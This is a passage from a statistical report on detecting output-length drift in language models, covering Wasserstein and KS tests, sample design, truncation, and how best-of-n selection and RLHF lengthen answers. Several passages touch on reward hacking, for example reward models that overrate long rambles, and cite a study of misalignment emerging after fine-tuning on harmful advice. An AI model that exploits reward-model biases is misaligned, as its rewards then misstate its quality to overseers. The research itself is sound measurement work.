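Estimates of per-prompt drift are much noisier than estimates of pooled drift. If every prompt had this uniform distribution and the analyst drew 16 responses to each prompt from each model, the expected distance for a single prompt would be about 44 tokens. Averaging over 500 prompts would make the estimate more stable but wouldn't lower it, because the distance for each prompt is biased upward. The pooled distance, which uses all 8,000 responses from each model, would have a noise floor of about 2 tokens. Adding prompts therefore improves the pooled estimate, but the per-prompt estimate also needs more responses to each prompt.

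A measured noise floor is better than the formula because the formula assumes that all responses are independent, and real prompts have different length distributions. The second set of reference responses must have the same number of prompts and responses per prompt as the first. The reference samples should also be collected under the same conditions as the comparison. Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances, so if the two models run on different servers, the two reference samples should too.

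Reporting the measured distance and the noise floor separately is safer than subtracting one from the other, because subtraction overcorrects when the drift is large. If every response gets 200 tokens longer, the random gaps mostly make an already positive difference a little larger or smaller, and they roughly cancel. The expected W1 is then close to 200, so subtracting the noise floor of 17.7 would make the estimate worse.

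### The permutation test

A single noise-floor figure doesn't show how unusual a somewhat larger distance would be. If the distance averages 17.7 tokens for unchanged models, a measured distance of 25 tokens might be real drift or an unlucky sample.

Standard tables show how large a KS distance is likely to arise by chance. They work for any continuous data because the distribution of these chance distances does not depend on the underlying distribution $F$. W1 has no such table because its expected value depends on $F$. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, trace the links between W1, KS and energy-distance tests, partly to look for a Wasserstein test that does not depend on the underlying distribution.

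A permutation test avoids the problem by building its own table from the data. If training changed nothing, then the label "before" or "after" on a response carries no information, and shuffling the labels should produce distances like the one observed. The analyst takes all the responses to a prompt, randomly assigns half to each model, does the same for every other prompt and recomputes W1. After $B$ shuffles, of which $b$ give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

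$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

For example, if 12 of 999 shuffles reach the observed distance, $p = 0.013$.

The test should shuffle labels only within each prompt, so that both sides keep the same mix of easy and hard prompts. It then checks whether the length distribution changed for any prompt. A pooled W1 will still miss changes that cancel across prompts, so an analyst who suspects such changes should use the per-prompt distance instead.

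*Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) notes that a permutation test based on W1 is exact whatever the distribution of the statistic. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for a test on data with many dimensions, which projects the data onto lines and measures the distance along each. Lengths have only one dimension, so they need no projection.

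The guarantee holds for one comparison made under equal conditions. It doesn't hold if a server change affects only one of the models, and an operator who repeats the test every week will eventually get a false alarm. As with the KS test, a small p-value doesn't show that the drift is large.

### Responses to the same prompt are not independent

Suppose that an analyst has 16 responses to each of 100 prompts. Treating them as 1,600 independent responses makes the results look more precise than they are, because a prompt that calls for a long answer tends to get 16 long answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the lengths of two responses to the same prompt, then $k$ responses per prompt multiply the variance of the average length by the design effect,

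$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

The variation within and between prompts that Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota reported implies a $\rho$ of roughly 0.14 for the untuned Qwen model and 0.55 for the model that had already learned to reason at length. With 16 responses per prompt, the design effects are about 3.1 and 9.3, so the 1,600 responses are equivalent to about 510 independent ones for the first model and 170 for the second.

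Asking both models the same prompts removes much of this penalty from the comparison, because a demanding prompt lengthens both models' answers. Some of it remains because training may lengthen answers to some prompts far more than to others, and the sample may happen to include many prompts of one sort.

Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on medical advice that was partly or wholly harmful, then looked for changes in their answers to unrelated questions. Two of the three test batteries had 30 questions each, with every question asked in six paraphrases. Replies to paraphrases of the same question resembled one another, and in six comparisons on one battery the design effect ranged from 0.9 to 3.0. With a design effect of 3.0, 180 replies gave about as much information as 60 independent ones.

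The required sample size grows quickly as the change gets smaller. Kaplan calculated that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, and more if the replies share questions. Kaplan also points out that a well-known evaluation in this field uses only eight questions. That evaluation has eight independent units, however many replies a researcher collects.

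Kaplan's solution was to resample each question with all its paraphrases, and the same method works for length. The analyst draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. All responses from both models are kept with each prompt drawn. The analyst recomputes W1 and the mean shift, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure is its interval.

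Unlike the interval for the mean shift, the interval for W1 almost never includes zero, even if the model hasn't changed. Resampling also adds noise that pushes small distances upwards. The permutation test is therefore the right way to test for drift, and the interval is useful for judging the size of the drift once it is clearly above the noise floor.

To check that the 95% intervals had the right coverage, Kaplan compared two independent samples from each of 40 model configurations. The true difference was always zero, so about 2 of the 40 intervals for each battery should have excluded zero. The counts were 2, 1 and 0 for the three batteries. An analyst of length drift can run the same check on mean shifts by repeatedly splitting the reference responses in half at random.

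A study that finds no drift should state how large a drift it could have missed. Kaplan uses a threshold of 2.8 standard errors, the smallest change that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. In the uniform example with 100 independent responses per model, the standard error of the mean shift is 16.3 tokens, so the smallest reliably detectable shift is about 46 tokens. A study of that size could easily miss a 20-token increase, which is 10% of an average length of 200 tokens.

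Length can be measured more consistently than disposition, because a tokenizer gives the same count every time. An AI judge scored the replies in Kaplan's study, and its inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in those six comparisons. Most of the noise, however, came from the randomness of the models themselves, which also affects length measurements.

### What a few very long responses do to the estimate

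Length drift is easier to estimate in the uniform example because no response can exceed 400 tokens, whereas real length distributions often have a heavy tail of very long responses. In the chatbot data from *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, the longest 10% of outputs contained 35.7% of all tokens.

One very long response can dominate a small sample. Suppose we sample 100 responses from each model, and the longest is 400 tokens in one sample and 5,000 in the other. That pair alone adds 46 tokens to W1, more than twice the noise floor in the uniform example. It moves the mean by the same amount but barely changes the median. For this reason, Wang and colleagues train their length predictors on the median of repeated responses or on the whole set, rather than on a single draw.

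Heavy tails also slow the rate at which more data helps. The noise in W1 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ only if the tail is light enough. *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* (2017) gives the condition as

$$\int_0^\infty \sqrt{P(L>t)}\;dt < \infty.$$

According to *Improved rates for Wasserstein deconvolution with ordinary smooth error in dimension one* (2014), the expected distance between a sample and its source can shrink arbitrarily slowly if the condition fails. For a tail that falls as $t^{-\alpha}$, the condition holds only if $\alpha$ is above 2. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the noise falls roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many responses instead of four.

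Whether real outputs meet the condition is hard to say. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, studied 14,301 answers by GPT-4o to questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They counted words and fitted the generalized extreme value distribution,

$$F(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

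where $\mu$ sets the location, $\sigma$ the spread and $\xi$ the weight of the tail. With a positive $\xi$, the probability of exceeding $x$ words falls as $x^{-1/\xi}$. This distribution fitted better than a log-normal or a Weibull, but it missed the longest answers, so they added a separate curve for the top 5%, which began at about 109 words.

Jiao and colleagues seem to have misread a sign when they described their fits as "Weibull-type" and concluded that output lengths are bounded. They report a shape of about −0.41 from the SciPy library, which reverses the usual sign of this parameter, so the value corresponds to $\xi = 0.41$ and a heavy tail without an upper bound. Their separate curve for the longest answers also has a positive shape, 0.362.

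Read this way, the two fits imply $\alpha$ of about 2.4 and 2.8, so the tails are just light enough for the square-root rule to hold. But the estimate is fragile. A different criterion, which started the tail at the 97th percentile instead of the 95th and explicitly penalized heavy tails, lowered the shape parameter to 0.183, which implies an $\alpha$ of 5.5.

The study also shows which conditions most need to be held constant. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved the location from 25.6 to 26.2 words and the spread from 13.6 to 14.2, with overlapping confidence intervals. Putting the phrase "As previously stated," before the question had a clearer effect, lowering the location by 1.2 words at temperature 0 and 1.4 at temperature 0.7, and cutting the spread by 11% to 12%. A stray phrase in a prompt template could therefore produce more apparent drift than a substantial change in temperature,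 at least for short factual answers. Jiao and colleagues also report that the phrase made extreme answers 7.4% more common at the higher temperature, but the counts were 87 and 81, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The scheduling paper's data suggest an even heavier tail. The paper fitted several distributions to each prompt separately and counted how often a KS test found no significant misfit. The exponential distribution, which corresponds to a constant probability of stopping, passed for 10.7% of prompts, and the log-normal passed for 60.3%. The log-t, in which the logarithm of the length follows Student's t-distribution, did best, passing for 93.1%. These pass rates are somewhat inflated because the test used the same responses as the fit.

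Without a token limit, a log-t distribution has no finite mean, because its tail falls as a power of $\ln x$, more slowly than any power of $x$. The sample average would keep growing as the sample grew, and W1 from any reference with a finite mean would be infinite. The scheduling paper avoids this by capping lengths at the token limit when it computes averages. The log-t tail is heavier than the power law that the same paper derives from its theory of stopping rates, and 100 responses per prompt are too few to tell which is right.

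In practice every service has a token limit, and bounded lengths always satisfy the tail condition. The average and W1 of capped lengths are finite but depend on the limit, so a study should report the limit alongside them. If W1 is computed on log lengths instead, the log-t distribution with the scheduling paper's parameters satisfies the condition even without a limit.

### Responses that hit one fixed limit

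Suppose that every response has the same limit of $C$ tokens. The sample shows what share of responses ended at each length below $C$, and what share were still running when they reached it. It contains no information about how much longer those would have been. W1 splits into a part that the analyst can estimate and a part that is lost:

$$W_1 = \sum_{n<C}|F(n)-G(n)| \;+\; \sum_{n\ge C}|F(n)-G(n)|.$$

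If each response that hits the limit is recorded as $C$ tokens long, the result is the first sum, which is a lower bound on W1. This bound can be far below W1, as an example with the invented models A and C shows. Without a limit, A's distance from the reference is 50 tokens and C's is 200. With a limit of 500 tokens, C's longest response is recorded as 500 tokens instead of 1,300, and C's distance falls to 40. A's distance is still 50, so A now seems to have drifted further than C.

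The capped mean shift is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true shift, and it can even have the wrong sign. If a reference model always writes 200 tokens and a trained model writes 100 half the time and 1,000 the other half, the true mean rises by 350 tokens. With a cap of 250 tokens, the trained model's recorded mean is 175, so its outputs appear to have become shorter.

A token limit doesn't change the quantiles that fall below it. If 20% of responses hit the limit, the median is unaffected but the 95th percentile is unknown. A study should therefore report the share of responses that hit the limit for each model. It should also record why each response ended, because a response that finishes naturally on its last permitted token has the same length as one cut off by the limit.

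The same problem arises in studies of reasoning under a token budget. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, collected ten responses from each of ten model configurations to 2,787 mathematics problems, and modelled lengths only up to the limit. For any budget, they estimate the shares of responses that are correct, incorrect or unfinished. Older Qwen models mostly failed by finishing with a wrong answer, while several stronger models more often failed by running out of tokens. Accuracy among finished responses would overstate how well these stronger models perform, because it leaves out their most common failure.

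Leaving out unfinished responses also distorts drift estimates. In Kaplan's main experiments, a reasoning model could write up to 8,000 tokens. If it ran out before answering, the software discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. The unmodified model almost never ran out, but the version fine-tuned on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of the questions, and the version fine-tuned on harmful advice on 40%. Comparing only the finished replies would have missed much of the increase in length.

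The discarded attempts may have mattered for disposition too. In a later experiment, Kaplan cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. A model whose training data was 75% harmful then showed a drift of about 4 percentage points, where the main experiment had detected none. Kaplan suspects that more of the drift occurs in the longest deliberations, but the supporting comparison was exploratory and its intervals overlapped.

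Regenerating responses that hit the length limit biases the sample toward short ones, because the software retries until a response fits. If the full lengths matter, it is better to raise the limit and continue each unfinished response from where it stopped.

### When limits vary between responses

Some of the lost information can be recovered if the length limit differs between responses, as it does when the limit applies to the prompt and response together. With a context window (the maximum total) of 512 tokens, a 100-token prompt leaves 412 tokens for the response, and a 400-token prompt leaves 112.

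The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses the responses with more room to estimate what would have happened to the others. Let $d_i$ be the number of responses that end at exactly $\ell_i$ tokens, and $n_i$ the number that are still running just before that point. The estimated share of responses with at most $x$ tokens is

$$\hat F(x) = 1-\prod_{i:\,\ell_i\le x}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

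Each factor is the proportion of responses still running at $\ell_i$ that continue past it. A response that hits its limit counts in $n_i$ only up to that limit.

For example, suppose that five responses have a limit of 200 tokens and five have a limit of 400. In the first group, two end at 100 and 150 tokens and three hit the limit. In the second, four end at 120, 180, 250 and 300 tokens and one hits the limit. Four of the ten responses have ended by 200 tokens, so 60% are still running at that point. Only three responses are observed beyond 200 tokens, and one of them ends at 250, so the estimated share that run past 250 is $0.6 \times 2/3$, or 40%. The estimate would be 20% if every cut-off were treated as a natural ending, and 17% if the unfinished responses were dropped.

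Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, applied the estimator to language models using a public collection of chatbot conversations. The assistant's last turn was the response, and everything before it was the prompt. Nagpal imposed a 512-token window on conversations whose full length was known, then estimated the share of responses with at most 256 tokens. The true share was 0.491.

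| Treatment of unfinished responses | Estimate, training split | Estimate, test split |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| Count them as complete | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Kaplan-Meier | 0.480 | 0.466 |

Both simple methods underestimated response length, and dropping unfinished responses was the worse of the two. Kaplan-Meier was closest on both splits but slightly overestimated length.

The estimator assumes that a response's length limit is unrelated to its natural length. This assumption could easily fail when the limit depends on the prompt, because long conversations may call for longer or shorter replies than brief ones. Jiao and colleagues found almost no linear correlation (−0.08) between the length of a question and the length of GPT-4o's answer. This is mildly reassuring, but their questions were all of one kind. An analyst can check the assumption by generating a small set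 of responses with a much higher limit and comparing the lengths of responses to short and long prompts.

To estimate drift, the analyst computes a Kaplan-Meier curve for each model and takes the area between the two curves, up to the longest length at which both samples still have responses running. This area leaves out any difference beyond that length, so it is still only a lower bound on W1. If every response has the same limit, the Kaplan-Meier curve is identical to the ordinary cumulative curve up to that limit, so using it doesn't improve the estimate.

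## How far can selecting by reward move length?

Selecting by reward changes output length only if responses of different lengths tend to get different rewards. Best-of-n sampling and KL-penalised training (the usual form of RLHF) both reweight the reference model's responses by reward, so one derivation covers them.

### Reward as a weight on each response

Consider a single prompt. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model writes the response $y$, and let $Q(y)$ be the share of its responses that score no higher than $y$. For $y$ to win a best-of-n draw, it must appear in one of the $n$ places, and the other $n-1$ responses must all score no higher. This gives

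$$\pi_n(y) = n\,Q(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

the formula used by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. It assumes that ties are negligible. With $n = 8$, a response at the very top of the reward ranking becomes eight times as likely as before, while one at the median falls to a sixteenth of its former probability.

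The distribution that exactly maximises the RLHF objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note, is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A real training run only approximates this distribution.

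In both cases the new probability is the old one multiplied by a weight $w(y)$, which rises with the reward and averages 1 over the reference model's responses. Adding up the probabilities of all responses with $\ell$ tokens gives the new length distribution $g$ in terms of the reference distribution $f$:

$$g(\ell) = \sum_{|y|=\ell} w(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = f(\ell)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[w(y) \,\big|\, |y|=\ell\big].$$

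Selecting by reward multiplies the share of responses at each length by their average weight. If 300-token responses have an average weight of 1.5, they become 50% more common, regardless of which of their features the reward model scores highly.

When the average weight rises steadily with length, the new cumulative curve lies below the reference curve everywhere, so W1 equals the mean shift. Otherwise, W1 can exceed the mean shift. For example, suppose responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens are equally likely, and the reward model scores the 200-token response highest and the other two equally. Best-of-2, with ties broken at random, raises the share of 200-token responses from 1/3 to 5/9. The mean stays at 200 tokens, but W1 is 22 tokens.

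### How the average moves

Because the weights average 1, the mean shift is exactly the covariance of length and weight, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

$$\Delta\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,L] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(L, w).$$

With a strong KL penalty, $\beta$ is large and the weight is close to $1 + (r - \bar r)/\beta$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Therefore

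$$\Delta\mu \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(L, r).$$

To first order, the drift in average length is proportional to the covariance of length and reward. Halving $\beta$ doubles the drift, as long as the drift is small.

The calculation applies to one prompt at a time and depends on how length and reward vary among responses to that prompt, because best-of-n never compares answers to different prompts. Hard prompts may get longer, lower-scoring answers, so a correlation computed across many prompts can be misleading and can even have the wrong sign.

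Best-of-n has a simple formula if length and reward are jointly normal. Let their correlation be $\rho$ and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of length. A response that scores one standard deviation above average is then $\rho\sigma$ tokens longer than average. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws,

$$\Delta\mu = \rho\,\sigma\,m_n.$$

For $n = 8$, $m_n$ is 1.42, so with a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 100 tokens, best-of-8 lengthens the average response by $0.5 \times 100 \times 1.42 = 71$ tokens. The table repeats this example for other values of $n$. It also lists the KL divergence and the win rate, which is how often the reward model scores the selected response above a fresh one from the reference model. The formulas, from Gui and colleagues, are $n/(n+1)$ for the win rate and $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence.

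| $n$ | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Mean shift (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 28 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 71 |
| 32 | 97.0% | 2.50 | 103 |
| 128 | 99.2% | 3.86 | 130 |

Most of the drift comes from the first few responses sampled. Going from 8 responses to 128 means generating sixteen times as many, but adds only 59 tokens of drift.

The normal model can badly understate drift at large $n$ if the reward model overrates a few unusual responses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ achieves an optimal win rate when the reward model misorders few pairs of responses, but they stress that best-of-n remains open to reward hacking when $n$ is large.

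Selecting by reward can greatly increase average length even when the reward model misorders few pairs. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of responses are worthless 2,000-token rambles that the reward model ranks above everything else. The others average 200 tokens, and their rewards are unrelated to their lengths. This reward model misorders only about 2% of pairs, and the reference average is 218 tokens. With best-of-8, the samples include at least one ramble 8% of the time, and a ramble is then selected, which raises the average to 339 tokens. With best-of-128, this happens 72% of the time, and the average is about 1,500 tokens.

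Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-n that penalizes responses whose probability would rise by more than a set factor, and they prove that its performance does not decline as $n$ grows. In the example, a strict limit of 8 on that factor would keep rambles to at most 8% of outputs, however many responses the system drew.

### When the reward is length itself

Best-of-$n$ selection lengthens outputs most when the reward is length itself, because it then always picks the longest of the $n$ responses. Suppose the reference lengths are uniform between 0 and 400 tokens. A response has at most $x$ tokens with probability $u = x/400$, so the longest of eight has at most $x$ tokens with probability $u^8$. The average length of the longest is $400 \times 8/9$, so selection raises the mean from 200 tokens to about 356.

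W1 equals the mean shift of 156 tokens, because every quantile rises. The KS distance is 0.65, the largest value of $u - u^8$, which occurs where $8u^7 = 1$, at $u \approx 0.743$ or 297 tokens. Of the reference model's responses, 74% are no longer than this, compared with only 9% of the selected responses. The KL divergence is $\log 8 - 7/8 = 1.20$ nats.

At a KL of 1.20 nats, no policy could make outputs much longer than best-of-n does. Gui and colleagues show that, at any given KL, the best possible policy's win rate is less than one percentage point higher than best-of-n's. When lengths are uniformly distributed and length is the reward, the win rate is the mean length divided by 400, so the best possible policy would add at most another 4 tokens.

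Real responses to one prompt often vary less than this. Singhal and colleagues added 41 tokens by picking the longest of eight WebGPT answers. Best-of-8 selection on the same model and questions can't add more than that, whichever reward model is used.

KL-penalised training has no such limit, because it can make rare long responses common and the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ have no fixed maximum. On the same questions, RLHF with the usual penalty added 130 tokens. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO responses approached the experiment's maximum length, even with one method of combining scores from several reward models. A more conservative method of combining them gave shorter responses.

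### What the KL divergence limits

Length is a function of the response, so the length distribution cannot move further in KL than the whole policy does. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average of $w\log w$ over the reference model's responses. The KL divergence over lengths is the same average, except that the average weight at each length replaces the individual weights. Since $w\log w$ is a convex function (its graph curves upwards), averaging the weights beforehand can only lower the result:

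$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The difference comes from changing which responses the model writes at a given length. In the uniform example it is zero, because the weight depends on length alone. With KL-penalised training in the jointly normal case, length accounts for $\rho^2$ of the total, which is a quarter when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5.

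This bound also limits the KS distance. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, and KS never exceeds total variation. At 1.20 nats the limit is 0.78, and the KS distance in the uniform example is not far below it, at 0.65.

The formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n. Several earlier papers treated it as exact, but Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a model that has two equally likely responses. The formula is accurate when $n$ samples rarely include the same response twice, which is more plausible for long answers than for short ones.

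Suppose the two equally likely responses are 100 and 300 tokens long, and the longer one scores higher. Best-of-8 returns the longer one 255 times out of 256, which raises the mean length from 200 tokens to 299. The formula gives a KL of 1.20 nats for this drift in length, but the true KL is 0.67 nats.

A small KL can still allow a large W1, because KL has no unit of length. Lowering the chance of stopping at each token from $p = 1/100$ to $q = 1/200$ doubles the average length to 200 tokens. If nothing else about the model changes, the KL at each token is

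$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \approx 0.00155 \text{ nats}.$$

The KL for a whole response is therefore $200 \times 0.00155 = 0.31$ nats, about a quarter of the KL of best-of-8.

When stopping probabilities are small, multiplying the average length by $k$ requires a KL divergence of about $k - 1 - \log k$ nats, almost regardless of the starting length. Doubling the average therefore takes about 0.31 nats whether it starts at 100 or 1,000 tokens, although W1 is 100 tokens in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

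Lowering the stopping probability also adds tokens with less KL divergence from the reference model than picking the longest response does. With the same reference model, the longest of three responses averages about 183 tokens, at a divergence of 0.43 nats. This is consistent with best-of-n being near-optimal for win rate, because win rate depends only on how responses rank, not on how many tokens separate them.

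If the reference lengths have a power-law tail, as the theory of stopping rates earlier in this report predicts, KL places no limit on the mean length. Slightly raising the probability of extremely long responses adds very little KL but can add any number of tokens to the mean. In practice, the token limit caps the increase.

### The BoNBoN experiments

In 2024, Gui and colleagues compared length drift across several of these methods in single-turn dialogue, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and in summaries of Reddit posts. The reference model was Pythia-2.8b, a small open model that they had fine-tuned on preferred answers. They used the same open reward model to relabel the preference data and to score every method, so each method was optimised for the reward it was scored on.

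For each prompt, they drew eight responses from the reference model and kept the best and the worst. They trained some models on these pairs and others on the datasets' original pairs, using DPO and a related method, IPO, each with several strengths of KL control.

Their own method, BoNBoN, trains a model to imitate best-of-n so that users don't have to wait for eight responses. One part of its loss uses the best and worst responses. Relative to the reference model, best-of-n raises the log-probability of the best response over that of the worst by an average of

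$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k},$$

which is 18.15 nats for $n = 8$. The loss is the squared difference between this target and the gap that the model has learned.

On its own, this loss can make outputs longer, because the gap can also grow when both responses become less likely and the worse one falls further. The lost probability must then go to other responses, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones. BoNBoN therefore adds ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses, which keeps their probability high. Fine-tuning alone improved only marginally on the reference model.

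In theory, best-of-8 should win 88.9% of comparisons with the reference model. Best-of-8 changed the average response length little, and BoNBoN came close to it in both win rate and average length. DPO and IPO could match BoNBoN's win rate, but at those settings they sometimes nearly doubled the average length.

The paper illustrates the difference with models that all won about 85% of comparisons. When a user asked for a list of dirty words, the BoNBoN model declined in 7 words, while the model trained with IPO on the original data used 55, including a closing line that said it hoped the response had been helpful.

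Gui and colleagues seem to go too far in presenting the small change in length under best-of-n as something their theory predicts. The theory shows that best-of-n gets nearly the highest win rate for its KL, but not that the KL comes from changes in something other than length. If the judge had rewarded length alone, best-of-8 would have lengthened the outputs as much as any choice among eight responses can. The small change suggests that, for these prompts, the judge's scores had little to do with length or the eight responses were similar in length.

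The experiments also showed that models with similar estimated KL differed widely in average response length. Gui and colleagues point out that KL over whole responses is very difficult to estimate from a finite sample, and that training against such an estimate may exploit its errors. The stopping example suggests another reason estimated KL can miss large changes in length, since even a perfect estimate would rise by only 0.31 nats when the average length doubled. A developer who wants to know whether length has drifted should measure it directly.

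### Adding length to the selection rule

A selection rule can take length into account explicitly. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, tested one they call sentence-length-regularised best-of-n. It returns the response that maximises

$$R(y) - \frac{\lambda}{|y|},$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward, $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Despite the name, this isn't a length penalty in the usual sense, because the subtracted term is largest for short responses. With $\lambda = 20$, a 20-token response loses 1 point of reward and a 200-token response loses 0.1.

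Given the same candidates, the rule never picks a shorter response than plain best-of-n does, so any drift relative to plain best-of-n must be towards longer outputs. Plain best-of-n picks the response with the highest reward. Another response can score higher under the rule only if the length term lowers its score by less, which requires it to be longer.

The rule was introduced to address a problem with KL-regularised best-of-n, an earlier method meant to prevent reward hacking. When a method picks a single response $y$, the KL divergence of that choice from the reference model is $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Each extra token usually lowers the probability of the whole response, so penalising this KL tends to favour short responses. In the version of Mistral 7B that Ichihara and colleagues used, the correlation between a response's length and its probability was between −0.85 and −0.92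 on the three datasets.

They drew 128 responses per prompt, with a limit of 256 tokens, and selected among them with one of five reward models. They then used a stronger reward model to compare each choice with plain best-of-n's, counting ties as half a win. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the KL-regularised rule won only about 26% of comparisons with two of the reward models, even at the weakest setting they tried. The length-regularised rule won between 50.1% and 52.0% on AlpacaFarm, and between 49.9% and 54.8% across all three datasets.

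These gains are small, and the judge may have been biased toward longer responses. On AlpacaFarm, its scores had a correlation of −0.22 with the reference model's probabilities, which suggests such a bias. But the largest gains came on the harmlessness prompts, where that correlation was slightly positive, so length bias is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

An ordinary length penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward for every token. If reward and length are jointly normal, subtracting $\rho s/\sigma$ per token, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward, makes the adjusted reward uncorrelated with length and removes the drift completely. The gain in the original reward is then multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With a correlation of 0.5, this eliminates all 71 tokens of drift and reduces the reward gain by 13%. Whether that loss matters depends on whether the longer answers that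 the reward model scores higher are actually better.

### Length under more recent reward models

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) provide one of the few recent measurements of how selecting by reward affects length. To build a training dataset of difficult, specialised questions, they generated five answers to each question and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then the top model on a reward model leaderboard. The highest-scoring answers were 7.5% longer than the lowest-scoring ones. The longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of questions, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31.

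The 7.5% compares the best answers with the worst, so it overstates the drift from the reference average. If the best and worst answers are about equally far from that average, selection lengthened the answers by about 3.6%. That is just under 50 tokens at the dataset's average length of around 1,300 tokens.

Reward can correlate with length and still produce a drift this small if the answers to each question have similar lengths. If the correlation of 0.31 holds within prompts, the normal formula implies that the standard deviation in length among the five answers to a question was only about 10% of their mean. Yin and colleagues generated them at a temperature below 1, which tends to make responses more alike. For the untuned Qwen model that Nohara and colleagues studied, the standard deviation within prompts was 1.10 times the mean. The same correlation would lengthen its outputs by roughly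 40%, but the formula is only a rough guide here because lengths this widely spread are far from normally distributed.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 between length and reward, for reward models whose training was meant to remove length bias. A correction tested in the paper raised the 0.37 to 0.44. If the uncorrected correlations also held among responses to the same prompt, and length had a standard deviation of 100 tokens, best-of-8 would add about 55 tokens at 0.37 and 40 at 0.27.

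Anyone who runs best-of-n can measure the drift without generating any more text, because the rejected responses are a sample from the reference model. A large set of candidates also shows what smaller values of $n$ would have done. If $N$ responses to a prompt are ranked from the lowest reward to the highest, the one at rank $k$ is the best in a random subset of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{k-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}.$$

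Weighting each response's length by this probability estimates the length distribution under best-of-$n$. With 128 responses per prompt, an operator could plot the drift for every $n$ up to 128 and see how many tokens each increase in reward adds.

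## Why does preference training make answers longer?

Preference training makes answers longer mostly by amplifying a small human preference for length. People choose the longer of two answers a little more often than the shorter one. A reward model trained on their choices gives longer answers much higher scores, and reinforcement learning then makes long answers far more common. DPO has no separate reward model but also lengthens answers, partly because its loss sums log probabilities over tokens.

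### From preference data to the trained model

Singhal and colleagues traced this chain in three settings, all with Llama-7B. WebGPT has preference labels from people. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers and was prompted to make one of them worse.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
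|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The correlations are calculated across eight responses to the same prompt, and drift depends on this within-prompt correlation. In the normal model of the previous section, a reward whose correlation with length is 0.72 causes 72% as much drift as selecting by length alone. Picking the longest of eight WebGPT answers added 41 tokens, so best-of-8 with this reward model would add about 30, far less than RLHF did.

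To find out why the reward models favored longer answers so much more than the preferences in their training data did, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each model ranked every training pair. For most pairs the confidence stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When a model was confident, it mostly favored the longer answer, including on pairs it ranked wrongly. Length seems to have been an easy pattern to learn in data that was otherwise hard to learn from. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the human choice 61.5% of the time, not much better than the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer.

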